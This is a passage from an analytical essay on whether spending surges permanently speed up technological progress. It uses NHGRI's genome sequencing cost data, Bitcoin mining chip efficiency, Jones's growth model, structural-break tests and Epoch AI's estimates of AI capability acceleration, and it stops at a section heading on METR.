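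Second-generation machines read millions of DNA fragments at once. In machines from Illumina, the American company that came to dominate the market, the fragments stick to a glass slide. In each round, fluorescent bases attach to the fragments and a camera photographs the whole slide, which identifies one more base in every fragment. BlueSci (2010), a Cambridge science magazine, traces this technology to the university's chemistry department. Packing more fragments onto a slide yields more sequence from roughly the same chemicals and labor, so there was still plenty of room to lower the cost per base after the first machines went on sale.

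The new reads were much shorter, at 75 to 150 bases, which made them harder to piece together. NHGRI assumes that these machines must read each part of a genome 30 times on average, compared with 6 times for Sanger's method. A genome therefore takes about 900 million reads of 100 bases, instead of 33 million reads of 550. Because each genome required more raw bases, the cost of a raw base fell further than the cost of a genome. It fell about 4,600-fold in four years. Short reads also need a finished human genome as a guide, and NHGRI's figures from 2008 onward assume that one is available.

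The sharp bend in the cost curve partly reflects a change in which machines NHGRI counted. 454 Life Sciences launched the first second-generation machine in the autumn of 2005, according to Pincock's *The DNA behind DNA*, but NHGRI's figures cover only Sanger machines until October 2007 and only second-generation machines from January 2008. A statistical test for a structural break would almost certainly find one at that date, but it couldn't distinguish a new method from a new way of counting. The switch explains only a small part of the fall, however. The cost dropped about fivefold in the six months after October 2007 and another 175-fold by October 2011, as the new machines improved.

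### Paying for volume and paying for new methods

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that produced the first human sequence, took thirteen years and ended in 2003. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give its cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That total includes spending on genetic maps, early technology and the genomes of other species. The draft human sequence of 2000 cost about $300 million worldwide, and finishing it cost another $150 million.

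Most of the sequencing money paid for more output. Limn's *The Genomic Open* reports that in the autumn of 1998 the Sanger Center in Britain bought 30 new capillary machines at $300,000 each, and Eric Lander's center in Massachusetts bought 125. Applied Biosystems, which made them, sold a billion dollars' worth of sequencing machines in 1999. Schloss explains in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that production projects generally make existing methods cheaper and more reliable. A center that has to report its output several times a year has little reason to spend years on an idea that may fail.

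NHGRI therefore set up a separate program for new methods, which became known as the $1,000 genome program. It aimed to cut the cost of sequencing a genome a hundredfold in five years, to $100,000, and a hundredfold again in the next five. NHGRI (2004) announced a first round of more than $38 million, about what Lander's 125 machines would have cost at $300,000 each. NHGRI gave two grants totaling $7 million to 454, and $2.5 million to LI-COR, a Nebraska company working on a way to read single molecules.

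The program had awarded about $220 million by its last round in 2014, according to Meredith Salisbury, a journalist who interviewed Schloss that year. NHGRI's sequencing centers received almost $1.3 billion between 2004 and 2014, nearly six times as much. They received $163 million in fiscal 2004, as Anderson reported in *NHGRI awards $163 million*.

The program reached its first goal on time. NHGRI's cost per genome was below $100,000 by October 2009, five years after the first awards. The program missed its second goal, since the cost was still $5,731 in October 2014 and didn't drop below $1,000 until February 2019.

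### Which spending fits the timing?

| Year | Budget of NHGRI's sequencing centers, millions of dollars | Cost per genome that autumn |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 23 | |
| 2002 | 199 | $61.4 million |
| 2004 | 163 | $18.5 million |
| 2007 | 124 | $7.1 million |
| 2009 | 111 | $70,333 |
| 2011 | 110 | $7,743 |
| 2015 | 73 | $1,245 |
| 2020 | 60 | $512 |

The budget for sequencing in volume peaked in 2002 and had fallen by 38% by 2008, when the cost of sequencing began to drop steeply. The budget kept falling while sequencing improved 5.5-fold a year. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that buying more sequencing made it cheap. The awards for new methods fit the timing better, because they came about three years before the drop began.

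But the awards can't have created the first of the new methods. 454 launched its machine only a year after winning its grants, and NHGRI's announcement describes the work as scaling up a system the company already had. Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues say in *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (2020) that the alternatives to Sanger's method in 2003 were based on older ideas that nobody had fully developed. The grants probably sped up work already under way.

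Private investors had paid for a good deal of that work. CuraGen, a listed biotechnology company, owned most of 454 when 454 won its larger NIH grant, according to Bionity's *454 Life Sciences Receives $5 million NIH Grant for Ultraminiaturized Technology* (2004). In 2007 Roche bought 454 for about $155 million, and Illumina bought Solexa, which had developed Illumina's sequencing method, for about $600 million in shares. These prices suggest that the commercial stakes were far larger than the grants, though they don't show how much the companies had spent on research.

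Salisbury writes that NHGRI invested to some degree in every sequencer on the market. That count is generous, because it includes money for laboratories that got early access to a machine and worked out how to use it well. Bio-IT World's *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants* (2014) calls the program a terrific success but says NHGRI can hardly claim sole credit, which seems about right. Much of the published history comes from people who ran NHGRI's programs, so it may favor the agency.

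The money spent on sequencing volume helped indirectly. It produced the reference genome that makes short reads useful, and it paid for centers with the staff to test new machines and report problems to manufacturers. It also created a billion-dollar market for sequencing machines, which gave investors a reason to fund a replacement. The Human Genome Project may well have brought the new methods some years sooner, even though it did not pay for much of their invention.

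Some sequencing methods took far longer to develop than any surge in spending lasted. Two researchers received an NHGRI grant in 1995 to read DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. A company first sold a machine that worked this way in 2015.

### Why Wright's law misleads here

NHGRI also recorded how much sequence its centers produced, so we can fit Wright's law. The fitted learning rate for the cost of a raw base was about 40% from 2001 to 2007, 58% during the steep fall and 40% again from 2011 to 2022. The wartime factories had learning rates of 14 to 20%.

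The fall in cost mostly caused the rise in output, rather than the reverse, so this is weaker evidence of learning from experience than it appears. The centers' budgets changed slowly, so when a base became ten times cheaper, they could produce about ten times as many. Nordhaus raises this objection to Wright's law, and the effect here was enormous. The centers were also customers of Illumina, and whatever its engineers learned from making machines and chemicals, they learned from sales to all customers. NHGRI's output figures don't measure those sales. The match between the first and last periods may also be a coincidence, because the output count leaves out everything the centers produced before 2001.

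### Why the fall slowed

Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that sequencing had become more expensive for the first time since records began. In NHGRI's series, the cost rose 12% between April and October 2012. From October 2011 to April 2015, sequence per dollar grew only 1.19-fold a year. The cost then fell threefold in a single quarter, which accounts for around 40% of the decline since 2011 on a logarithmic scale. After July 2015, sequence per dollar grew about 1.15-fold a year.

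Illumina's dominance is a plausible cause of the slowdown. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that its machines quickly took over production at NHGRI's centers, and that the agency stopped collecting figures on the two rival systems at the start of 2013. The centers' costs include whatever Illumina charged for machines and chemicals. But if a dominant supplier keeps its markup constant, its prices fall as fast as its costs. For dominance to slow the decline, Illumina must have raised its markup or been slower to sell better products.

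The drop in 2015 gives some support to the second possibility. It followed the arrival of the HiSeq X Ten, which Illumina sold as a set of machines for very large laboratories. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the chemistry was largely unchanged and the gain came from running many machines in parallel. If a threefold saving was available without new chemistry, a serious competitor might have pushed Illumina to offer it sooner. But without figures for Illumina's costs, we can't tell how much of the delay had commercial causes and how much was due to engineering.

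NHGRI's figures also include costs that don't shrink when the chemistry improves, such as labor, administration, utilities, overhead and the first stage of data processing. Suppose these stay at $250 per genome while everything else halves each year. Starting from $8,000, the total falls 48% in the first year but only 25% in the sixth. Fixed costs could therefore explain a good part of the slow progress since about 2016, but not the slowdown in 2012, when $250 would have been about 4% of the total.

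The series becomes less informative toward the end. NHGRI estimates the cost of a genome from the average cost of a base across many kinds of project, so a change in the mix of work can move the figure. The last two reports, for February and May 2022, both give $525, but in each of those quarters the centers produced only enough sequence for about 23 genomes, compared with about 18,000 in the quarter to November 2019. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) also notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation, though adjusting them would add only two or three percentage points to the yearly decline.

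NHGRI's cost series leaves out quality control, computers, the development of better methods and most of the analysis, such as finding where a person's DNA differs from the reference. Those costs were small compared with a $7 million sequence, but they could easily exceed the price of a $500 one. The series also doesn't adjust for better data. Newer machines that read long stretches of DNA cost more per genome but can resolve regions that short reads cannot.

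### Manufacturers' prices and the question of a second fall

Manufacturers now advertise prices much lower than NHGRI's last figure. As of 2024, Illumina claimed it could sequence a genome for as little as $200, according to the trade publication Front Line Genomics. Complete Genomics, a competitor, promoted a genome for less than $100 in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024). Another competitor, Ultima Genomics, announced an $80 genome in February 2025.

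These prices are not directly comparable with NHGRI's figures. A manufacturer's price typically covers the chemicals for a machine running at full capacity, while NHGRI also includes staff, equipment and overhead. NHGRI warns that companies and research institutions account for costs in different ways. Combining the two series would show a fall from $525 in May 2022 to $80 in February 2025. Sequence per dollar would appear to have nearly doubled every year, which would look like a new acceleration. The two measures have differed widely before. Illumina claimed the $1,000 genome in January 2014, five years before NHGRI's series first fell below that figure.

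A fairer comparison is between advertised prices. From Illumina's $1,000 in 2014 to Ultima's $80 in 2025, sequence per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year. That is close to the 1.29 in NHGRI's data since 2011 and far below 5.5, so no second steep fall had begun by early 2025. Competition seems to have returned and may have kept prices from stalling.

### How far ahead of the old trend?

Labs could still sequence cheaply after NHGRI cut its budget, so there was no reversion. As with optical fiber, whether the gain was a level shift or pull-forward depends on which earlier trend one extends. The table shows how many times cheaper a genome was than it would have been under each trend.

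| Trend continued from October 2007 | Growth factor | Lead in October 2011 | Lead in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 1.53 | 168 times | 27 times |
| April 2004 to October 2007 | 1.35 | 278 times | 171 times |

Measured against the longer trend, most of the lead had gone by 2022, and the rest would disappear around 2041 if both paces continued, which would make this a slow pull-forward. Measured against the shorter trend, the two lines are much closer to parallel, which is roughly a level shift.

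The shorter trend is probably the better guide. The cost halved between October 2003 and April 2004, around the time NHGRI stopped counting technology development in its figures, so some of the early decline may not be real. Sanger's method also seemed to have little room left for improvement. In GEN (2005), a company developing a successor described the big capillary machines as nearing the end of their life cycle. The company had an interest in that view, but the slowdown after 2004 supports it.

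The size of the gain is also the best reason to credit the new method rather than spending. NHGRI's largest yearly budget for its centers, in 2002, would have paid for 28 genomes at the October 2007 price. Its much smaller 2011 budget would have paid for about 14,000 at the October 2011 price. Sequencing 14,000 genomes with capillary machines would have cost $100 billion at the 2007 price.

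## Bitcoin mining chips

Bitcoin miners' income rises as soon as the price of bitcoin does, so money and hardware are linked much more directly than in DNA sequencing, which became far cheaper while its main public funder was cutting its budget. The energy the best mining machine needs for one calculation fell 95-fold between January 2013 and June 2016. It has fallen only about tenfold in the ten years since, although far more money has gone into mining.

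### From the price of bitcoin to spending on machines

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. A miner combines the block's data with a number it can change and runs the combination twice through a fixed mathematical function called SHA-256. The result, called a hash, is unpredictable. The first miner to find a hash below a target value receives new bitcoins and the users' transaction fees. Miners have practically no shortcut for finding such a hash, so a miner's chances depend on its hash rate, the number of hashes it can try each second.

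About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a new block still appears every ten minutes on average. In 2017 miners worldwide therefore shared about 1,800 new bitcoins a day, however many machines they ran (Taylor 2017, *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*). If $p$ is the price of a bitcoin, $B$ the number paid out each day and $H$ the total hash rate, one unit of hash rate earns $pB/H$ a day.

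When the price doubles, so does every machine's income, and people buy more machines until the extra competition has used up the profit. If owning and running one unit of hash rate costs $c$ a day, that happens at about

$$H = \frac{pB}{c}.$$

This is the same identity as for scale metrics, where $pB$ is the amount miners can afford to spend and $1/c$ is the hash rate that a dollar buys. The reward for each block halves about every four years, so bitcoin's price has to double in that time to keep that amount constant.

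Miners also have a strong reason to hurry. Taylor calculates that if competition grew at its past average rate, a machine would earn 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Customers therefore paid in advance for hardware that didn't exist yet. The Kansas company Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in orders on a single day in June 2012 for machines it was still designing. The first dedicated mining machine delivered to a customer, an Avalon that had cost 108 bitcoins, earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day.

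### Energy per hash

Joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy needed to compute a trillion hashes, is an unusually clean efficiency metric. A hash is the same calculation today as in 2009, so the metric needs no adjustment for quality, unlike metrics for processors or genomes.

It also leaves out the price of the machine. Early in 2013, Avalon sold two batches of the same model at 75 bitcoins per machine. The dollar price rose from $1,600 to $5,500 in seven weeks because bitcoin had risen, so performance per dollar fell by about 70% with no change in the technology. Performance per dollar can also rise without better technology. ForkLog reports that the price of the newest machines fell from about $19 to $14 per terahash per second in September 2025, as mining became less profitable.

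The metric has some flaws. A miner can save energy by running a chip slowly at low voltage or by cooling it with water. A trick called ASICBoost exploited a pattern in the calculation to reduce the work required, but it gave only a one-time improvement of about 20%.

### The record

The table tracks the most efficient hardware across four kinds of chip. Miners first used general processors, then graphics cards, then field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits users can reconfigure. Since 2013 they have used application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) that can only compute hashes.

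Most figures up to 2020 come from *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020). The Antminer S7 figure comes from MiningBoard's *bitcoin mining hardware history*. The entries from November 2023 to January 2026 are power divided by speed, using a price list from the Iranian news agency ILNA, *قیمت انواع دستگاه ماینر امروز + جدول*. The last entry is from the manufacturer's specification (Bitdeer, 2026), which describes the manufacturing process only as "advanced".

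| Date | Hardware | Process node, nanometres | J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | ARM Cortex A9 (general processor) | Varies | 877,193 |
| September 2009 | ATI 5870M (graphics card) | 40 | 264,550 |
| August 2011 | X6500 (FPGA) | 45 | 43,000 |
| January 2013 | Avalon, first batch (ASIC, like all below) | 110 | 9,351 |
| October 2013 | KnCMiner Jupiter | 28 | 1,484 |
| September 2015 | Antminer S7 | 28 | 277 |
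| June 2016 | Antminer S9 | 16 | 98 |
| February 2018 | Ebang Ebit 10 | 10 | 92 |
| April 2019 | Antminer S17 | 7 | 36 |
| March 2020 | Antminer S19 Pro | 7 | 30 |
| November 2023 | Whatsminer M66S | – | 18.5 |
| September 2024 | Antminer S21 XP Hydro | – | 12.0 |
| January 2026 | Antminer S23 Hydro | – | 9.5 |
| April 2026 | SealMiner A4 Ultra Hydro | – | 9.45 |

Bitdeer allows a margin of 5% either way, so its machine and Bitmain's S23 are effectively tied. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining ASIC Machines for 2026* warns that the figures for several new models are not yet proven in use. Both machines are water-cooled, whereas the S19 Pro was air-cooled. Bitdeer's air-cooled version needs 10.9 J/TH, and using that figure lowers efficiency growth since March 2020 from a factor of 1.21 a year to 1.18.

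The starting point matters even more. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) gives 1,200 J/TH for the first ASIC of 2013, but Taylor's figures for Avalon's machine, 600 watts for 66 billion hashes a second, work out to about 9,100 J/TH. 1,200 J/TH would have been typical at the end of that year, so starting there misses most of the fastest improvement in the series.

| Period | Efficiency multiplied by | Growth factor per year | Price of bitcoin |
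|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2013 | 6.3 | 11 | Peaked at $266 in April and was rising again by October |
| October 2013 to June 2016 | 15 | 2.8 | Peaked at $1,242 in November 2013, then crashed |
| June 2016 to February 2018 | 1.07 | 1.04 | Rose to over $19,000 in December 2017 |
| February 2018 to March 2020 | 3.1 | 1.7 | Fell to just over $3,000 in December 2018 |
| March 2020 to November 2023 | 1.6 | 1.14 | Peaked near $69,000 in November 2021, then crashed |
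| November 2023 to April 2026 | 2.0 | 1.32 | Passed $100,000 in December 2024 |

Chip efficiency rose sharply with Bitcoin's price in 2013 but barely improved during the much larger boom of 2017. It may have improved more than it appears, because Taylor credits the manufacturer BitFury with about 70 J/TH by 2017. Still, the growth factor was only 1.14 in the period that includes the 2021 boom.

Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor quoted by CoinDesk (2020), saw the rising value of bitcoin as a strong motive for better hardware. In past cycles, however, major efficiency upgrades came in falling markets, according to TheMinerMag analysts cited in *Bitmain's New Antminer Launch Signals Profound Shift for Bitcoin Miners* (2025). Both can be right, because a chip designed with a boom's profits may not reach customers until after the crash. But money alone can't explain why efficiency grew 11-fold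 a year in 2013 and has never grown nearly as fast since.

### From old factories to new ones

The first ASIC designers had little money, so they used old manufacturing processes, which were cheap. ASICMiner, a Chinese start-up, raised about $160,000 in August 2012. Its chip used a 130-nanometre process, which Intel had first used 11 or 12 years earlier. According to Taylor, the masks alone for Butterfly Labs' chip, which used a more modern 65-nanometre process, cost $500,000.

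Even so, chips made on the old process beat all other mining hardware. Taylor estimates that ASICMiner's chip was 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28-nanometre graphics card. The graphics card was less efficient because it used much of its energy on circuits that hashing doesn't need.

Once ASICs had to compete with one another, designers moved quickly to better manufacturing processes. The Swedish company KnCMiner reached 28 nanometres in October 2013, nine months after the first ASICs. That process had then been in volume production for only about two years. By mid-2015 mining chips had reached 16 nanometres, the newest process available to their designers at the time.

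People in the industry noticed that this could not continue. In September 2014, CoinDesk reported that most miners were already using the latest process nodes and that progress was slowing for technical reasons that affected all chipmakers. From then on, mining companies mostly had to wait for the next node. The long stall after the S9 and the jump in 2018 and 2019 fit this explanation, since 7-nanometre production began in 2018.

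The later pace is ordinary for chips. From 2018 to 2026, the speed per watt of the top-ranked supercomputer grew by a factor of about 1.18 a year, almost the same rate as that of the best mining machine since 2020. Supercomputers and mining machines do very different work, so the close match is partly luck.

A single trend line doesn't show any of this. Song and Aste fitted one exponential curve to the efficiency of mining hardware from 2007 to 2020 and found that it had doubled every ten months on average. If that pace had continued from the S19 Pro, the best machine in April 2026 would have needed about 0.2 J/TH, roughly a fiftieth of what it actually needed.

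### Smaller transistors or better design?

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff make the best attempt to separate gains due to chip design from gains due to better manufacturing. They use data on more than 2,600 processors and graphics chips to estimate how much a chip should improve from better manufacturing alone. They then divide the measured gain by this estimate to get the part due to design, which they call the chip specialization return.

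Between the end of 2012 and mid-2016, the hashing speed of mining ASICs per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a factor of 307 to transistors and a factor of 1.7 to design, which makes transistors responsible for about 92% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

After the first ASICs, chip design made no net contribution to energy efficiency. Its contribution even fell for a time, probably because companies rushed to new manufacturing processes before learning to use them well. BitFury's carefully designed 55-nanometre chip of 2013 needed about 0.8 watts per billion hashes a second, while the first chips on the newer 28-nanometre process, from HashFast and CoinTerra, needed more than 1.1. Later designs made up the loss. The KnCMiner Jupiter and the Antminer S7 both used 28-nanometre chips, but the S7 was more than five times as efficient.

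If the comparison starts with graphics cards instead, specialization accounts for most of the gain. Taylor's 28-nanometre graphics card needed about 300,000 J/TH, and the better 28-nanometre ASICs of the following years needed about 700. Both use the same process, so specialization must account for nearly all of this roughly 400-fold gain. The total gain from the graphics card to the S9 was about 3,000-fold. Specialization accounts for around three quarters of that on a logarithmic scale, but designers could switch to dedicated circuits only once.

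Fuchs and Wentzlaff underestimated how much more efficient Bitcoin mining chips could become. They expected transistors to stop shrinking at 5 nanometres and estimated that mining efficiency could then improve only 1.4 to 5 times more. Their most optimistic limit works out to about 12 joules per terahash (J/TH), and several machines now use less. The chip industry kept shrinking transistors past 5 nanometres, and miners appear to have benefited.

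### Hash rate when the price falls

Total hash rate measures the scale of Bitcoin mining. It grew about ten-billion-fold from September 2010 to May 2020, according to Song and Aste. The best hardware became roughly 9,000 times as efficient over that period, so electricity use must have risen at least a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher electricity use accounts for about 60% of the growth in hash rate.

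Their figures also show that the pace depended strongly on new machines. Hash rate doubled every 261 days from mid-2011 to early 2013, every 38 days while the first ASICs were spreading, and every 198 days from early 2015. The sharp acceleration is real, but the 38-day figure can't hold for the full two years they assign to it, because the combined growth would then be about a hundred times too large.

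A fall in the bitcoin price can undo some of this growth within weeks. At the prices in ILNA's list, one terahash per second earns about 3.7 cents a day. Canaan (2026) reports paying an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. At that rate, the electricity for one terahash per second costs about 3.1 cents a day on an S19 Pro and about 1 cent on an S23. If the bitcoin price fell by a fifth, the S19 Pro's owner would lose money by running it, while the S23's owner would still cover the electricity bill. Many machines are closer in efficiency to the S19 Pro, including Canaan's own, which average 23.7 J/TH.

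Taylor found that dips in mining difficulty, which tracks hash rate, often followed the collapse of a price bubble, as owners unplugged inefficient machines. Mining can be slow to shrink after the price falls. Bitcoin's price peaked in December 2017, but mining's electricity use kept rising until the autumn of 2018, because machines already ordered were still arriving and earned enough to cover their electricity costs.

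Bitcoin's price isn't the only influence on total hash rate. When China banned mining in mid-2021, hash rate fell by about half, then recovered within months as miners moved abroad. In 2022 the price fell by more than half, but hash rate ended the year higher.

In the latest decline, hash rate had been falling for about 287 days by the end of July 2026, and difficulty was 19.9% below its peak, according to *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026), a monthly survey by the Chinese outlet Wu Blockchain (吴说区块链). That was the third-deepest fall since ASICs became common. Many mining companies were converting to AI data centers, so some of the lost hash rate may not return, although Canaan reported rising difficulty again in September.

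During that decline, manufacturers released the two most efficient machines ever sold. Hash rate partly reverted, while energy per hash kept falling.

### Catching up with a frontier and moving it

Mining companies used 28-nanometre and 16-nanometre manufacturing that makers of phone and graphics chips were already buying. Their spending moved them from older manufacturing processes to the most advanced ones available. Compared with mining on graphics cards, ASICs therefore brought a level shift, a lasting gain that could happen only once. By contrast, a surge that moves the frontier produces technology that nobody could buy before.

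Catching up with existing technology and speeding up the underlying technology can look identical on a chart of one product during a surge. One test is how old the technology in the product's main components was when the surge began. For the first mining ASICs, it was more than a decade old. If the product reaches its supplier's latest technology during the surge and then improves only at the supplier's pace, most of the gain was catching up. Another test is whether the supplier's own pace changed, and new process nodes did not start arriving faster in 2013.

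Supercomputers before 2008 had a similar one-time gain when buyers switched to mass-market processors. Intel's faster schedule in the 1990s was also partly catch-up, but new nodes were arriving faster across the industry too. No other industry had a better way of reading DNA in 2005, so the new sequencing machines advanced the state of the art, even though they used cameras and computers developed for other purposes.

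Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method gives a more precise test where enough data exist. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, applied it to several kinds of chip and found that design was still adding to the gains in deep learning, a newer field, but no longer in Bitcoin mining. A rising contribution from design suggests that a field's progress doesn't come only from buying better components. Gains from design can still run out, as they did for mining chips once engineers had removed nearly everything that hashing didn't need.

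## Telling a level shift from a lasting change of rate

A chart of mining-chip efficiency drawn in June 2016 would have shown no sign of the stall that followed. Any chart drawn during a surge has this problem. A standard economic model of research helps explain why, and simple statistics show how much data it takes to tell one trend from another.

### Accumulated research fixes the level

In older models of economic growth, an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified version. If $A$ is the level of a technology and $R$ the research effort going into it, the heart of the model is

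$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R A^{\phi}.$$

The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If $\phi$ were 1, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth forever. Jones takes it to be below 1, so ideas get harder to find and each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the one before. (He also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, which would not change the argument here.)

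Writing $\beta$ for $1-\phi$ and multiplying both sides by $\beta A^{\beta-1}$ turns the left side into the derivative of $A^{\beta}$. Integrating gives

$$A(t)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \beta\delta\int_0^t R(s)\,ds .$$

The level of technology therefore depends on the total research done so far, regardless of when it was done. This has the same form as Wright's law, with accumulated research in place of cumulative production. The technology grows $1/\beta$ times as fast as accumulated research. If effort grows at a steady rate $n$, accumulated research eventually grows at $n$ too, and the technology at $n/\beta$. The technology's growth rate rises permanently only if the growth rate of effort does.

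Moore's law gives a rough value for $\beta$. Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort on chips grew about 7% a year while the number of transistors doubled every two years, which is 35% a year in logarithms. That makes $1/\beta$ about 5. Suppose research effort on such a technology grows five times as fast as usual for four years, ending at three times its old path. The table shows how far ahead of its old trend the technology is under three endings to the surge.

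| Years since the surge began | Effort returns to its old path | Effort stays at three times its old path | Effort goes on growing at twice its old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 2.0 | 22 | 43 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 90 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 160 | 74,000 |

If effort returns to its old path, the lead fades, as it does for a factory under Wright's law after a single burst of orders, and the surge was a pull-forward. If effort stays at three times its old path, the lead levels off at about 270 times, which is a level shift. The rate of progress changes only if effort keeps growing faster than it did before.

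Between years 4 and 10, effort grows no faster than it did before the surge, but the technology still improves at twice its old rate because accumulated research is catching up with the higher level of effort. Someone who measured growth in year 10 could easily mistake this level shift for a permanent acceleration. Growth in the largest system, by contrast, slows as soon as spending levels off.

The numbers depend heavily on $\beta$, and chips are an extreme case. With a $1/\beta$ of 1, the lead at the end of the surge would be a factor of 1.22 instead of 2.7. $R$ also covers only research effort, while much of the money in a surge buys factories and equipment.

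### How well the model fits

If a lasting rise in investment or research made an economy grow permanently faster, American growth should have sped up as investment and research rose. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) found no large, persistent change in growth, and rejected many models that predicted one. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that output per person grew 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits output per person fairly well over the whole period.

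Half a century of steady growth in the United States may have been partly a slow level shift. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that the country has grown substantially faster than its long-run rate for over 50 years because education, research intensity and the allocation of talent and capital all improved. These improvements cannot go on indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

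In a rival family of models, research is spread over an ever larger number of products, and devoting a larger share of the economy to research permanently raises the growth rate. Herzer reports strong evidence for Jones-type models. That evidence is about whole economies, and a single technology may behave differently.

Data on individual technologies fit the model less well. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite earlier work in which performance kept improving exponentially even when the number of patents in the field did not grow exponentially. They conclude that such trends are independent of effort over the long term. If they are right, a surge has no lasting effect on the trend. But patents are a crude measure of effort, and effort probably does matter, though often it is effort in other fields. Optical fiber, for example,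 improved when digital chips became fast enough for coherent detection. Singh and colleagues themselves include science and spillovers from other technologies among the causes of the trend.

### Looking for a break

A test for a structural break fits one slope before a date and another after it, then asks whether chance could explain the difference. The answer depends on what chance can do to the series. *How predictable is technological progress?* compares two possibilities for $y$, the logarithm of cost:

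$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t .$$

In the model on the left, a bad year is a temporary departure from a fixed line. In the model on the right, the random walk with drift, the shocks $n_t$ are permanent, so costs can move far from their old line while the underlying pace $\mu$ never changes. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts technology costs better. They accept that real breaks happen, but not often enough or on a large enough scale to make trends useless for forecasting.

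The opposite mistake is to take a series for a random walk when it stays close to a fixed trend apart from one break. The econometrician Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the usual tests can lead to this mistake. He allowed for breaks at the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973, and concluded that most of the American economic series he examined were not random walks. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had chosen those dates knowing what the data looked like. When they estimated the break date from the data and adjusted the test for that search, the evidence against a random walk became weaker for several of the series.

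If the break date is fixed in advance, two slopes have to differ by 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95% level. Bai and Perron (1998) developed tests for one or more breaks at unknown dates, which use the largest difference found at any candidate date. For a single break in one coefficient, this raises the threshold to almost 3 standard errors. Searching through the dates while keeping the threshold at 1.96 will produce a "significant" break in roughly 40% of long series that have none.

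The growth of the TOP500 list, which slowed from 1.91 to 1.55 times a year, shows how much data a test needs. In logarithms, growth fell from 0.647 to 0.438, a difference of 0.209. Assume that yearly log growth scatters around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each year's shock is independent of the others. With $n$ years on each side of a known date, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2/n}$. It reaches the 95% level when

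$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.2}{0.209}\right)^2 \approx 7 .$$

With seven years of data on each side of the change, the test would detect a real slowdown of this size only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. An 80% chance of detection requires about 14 years on each side. If the date of the change is unknown, a 50% chance requires around 16.

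More frequent measurements would not help, because the best estimate of a random walk's average pace is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. It does not depend on the readings in between. If the same scatter of 0.2 came from temporary departures from a fixed line, five yearly readings on each side would be enough, and monthly readings would shorten the wait further.

### The acceleration of 2024

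Dozens of AI models come out each year, but the data cover only a few years. The best-known claim of a break concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the index. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the best-fitting one, 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration.

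The break date could plausibly lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later pace could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch AI also compared the bent line with a straight one on two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalize a model for each extra parameter. The bent line did better on both. But Epoch AI counted the break date as one parameter, and some statisticians argue that a date found by searching should count as three. On that basis, the bent line would still do slightly better on AIC, but the straight line would do better on BIC.

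More importantly, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, so a level shift would have appeared as a steeper slope rather than a sudden jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with several of these problems. It fits eight kinds of curve to the data available at one date, checks how well each predicts later models, then moves the date forward and repeats. A curve that fits only the past data does badly in this test. Progress sped up on three of the four measures of capability, including the index and METR's time horizon. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know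 the exact pace.

Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line started about 5 points above the one for other models, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that lead and the faster rate of improvement accounts for the rest, so the acceleration is more than a level shift so far.

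The speed-up may not be general. On the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI has only about a year of data on that measure from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break. But the measures on which progress did speed up are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

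### METR's doubling times

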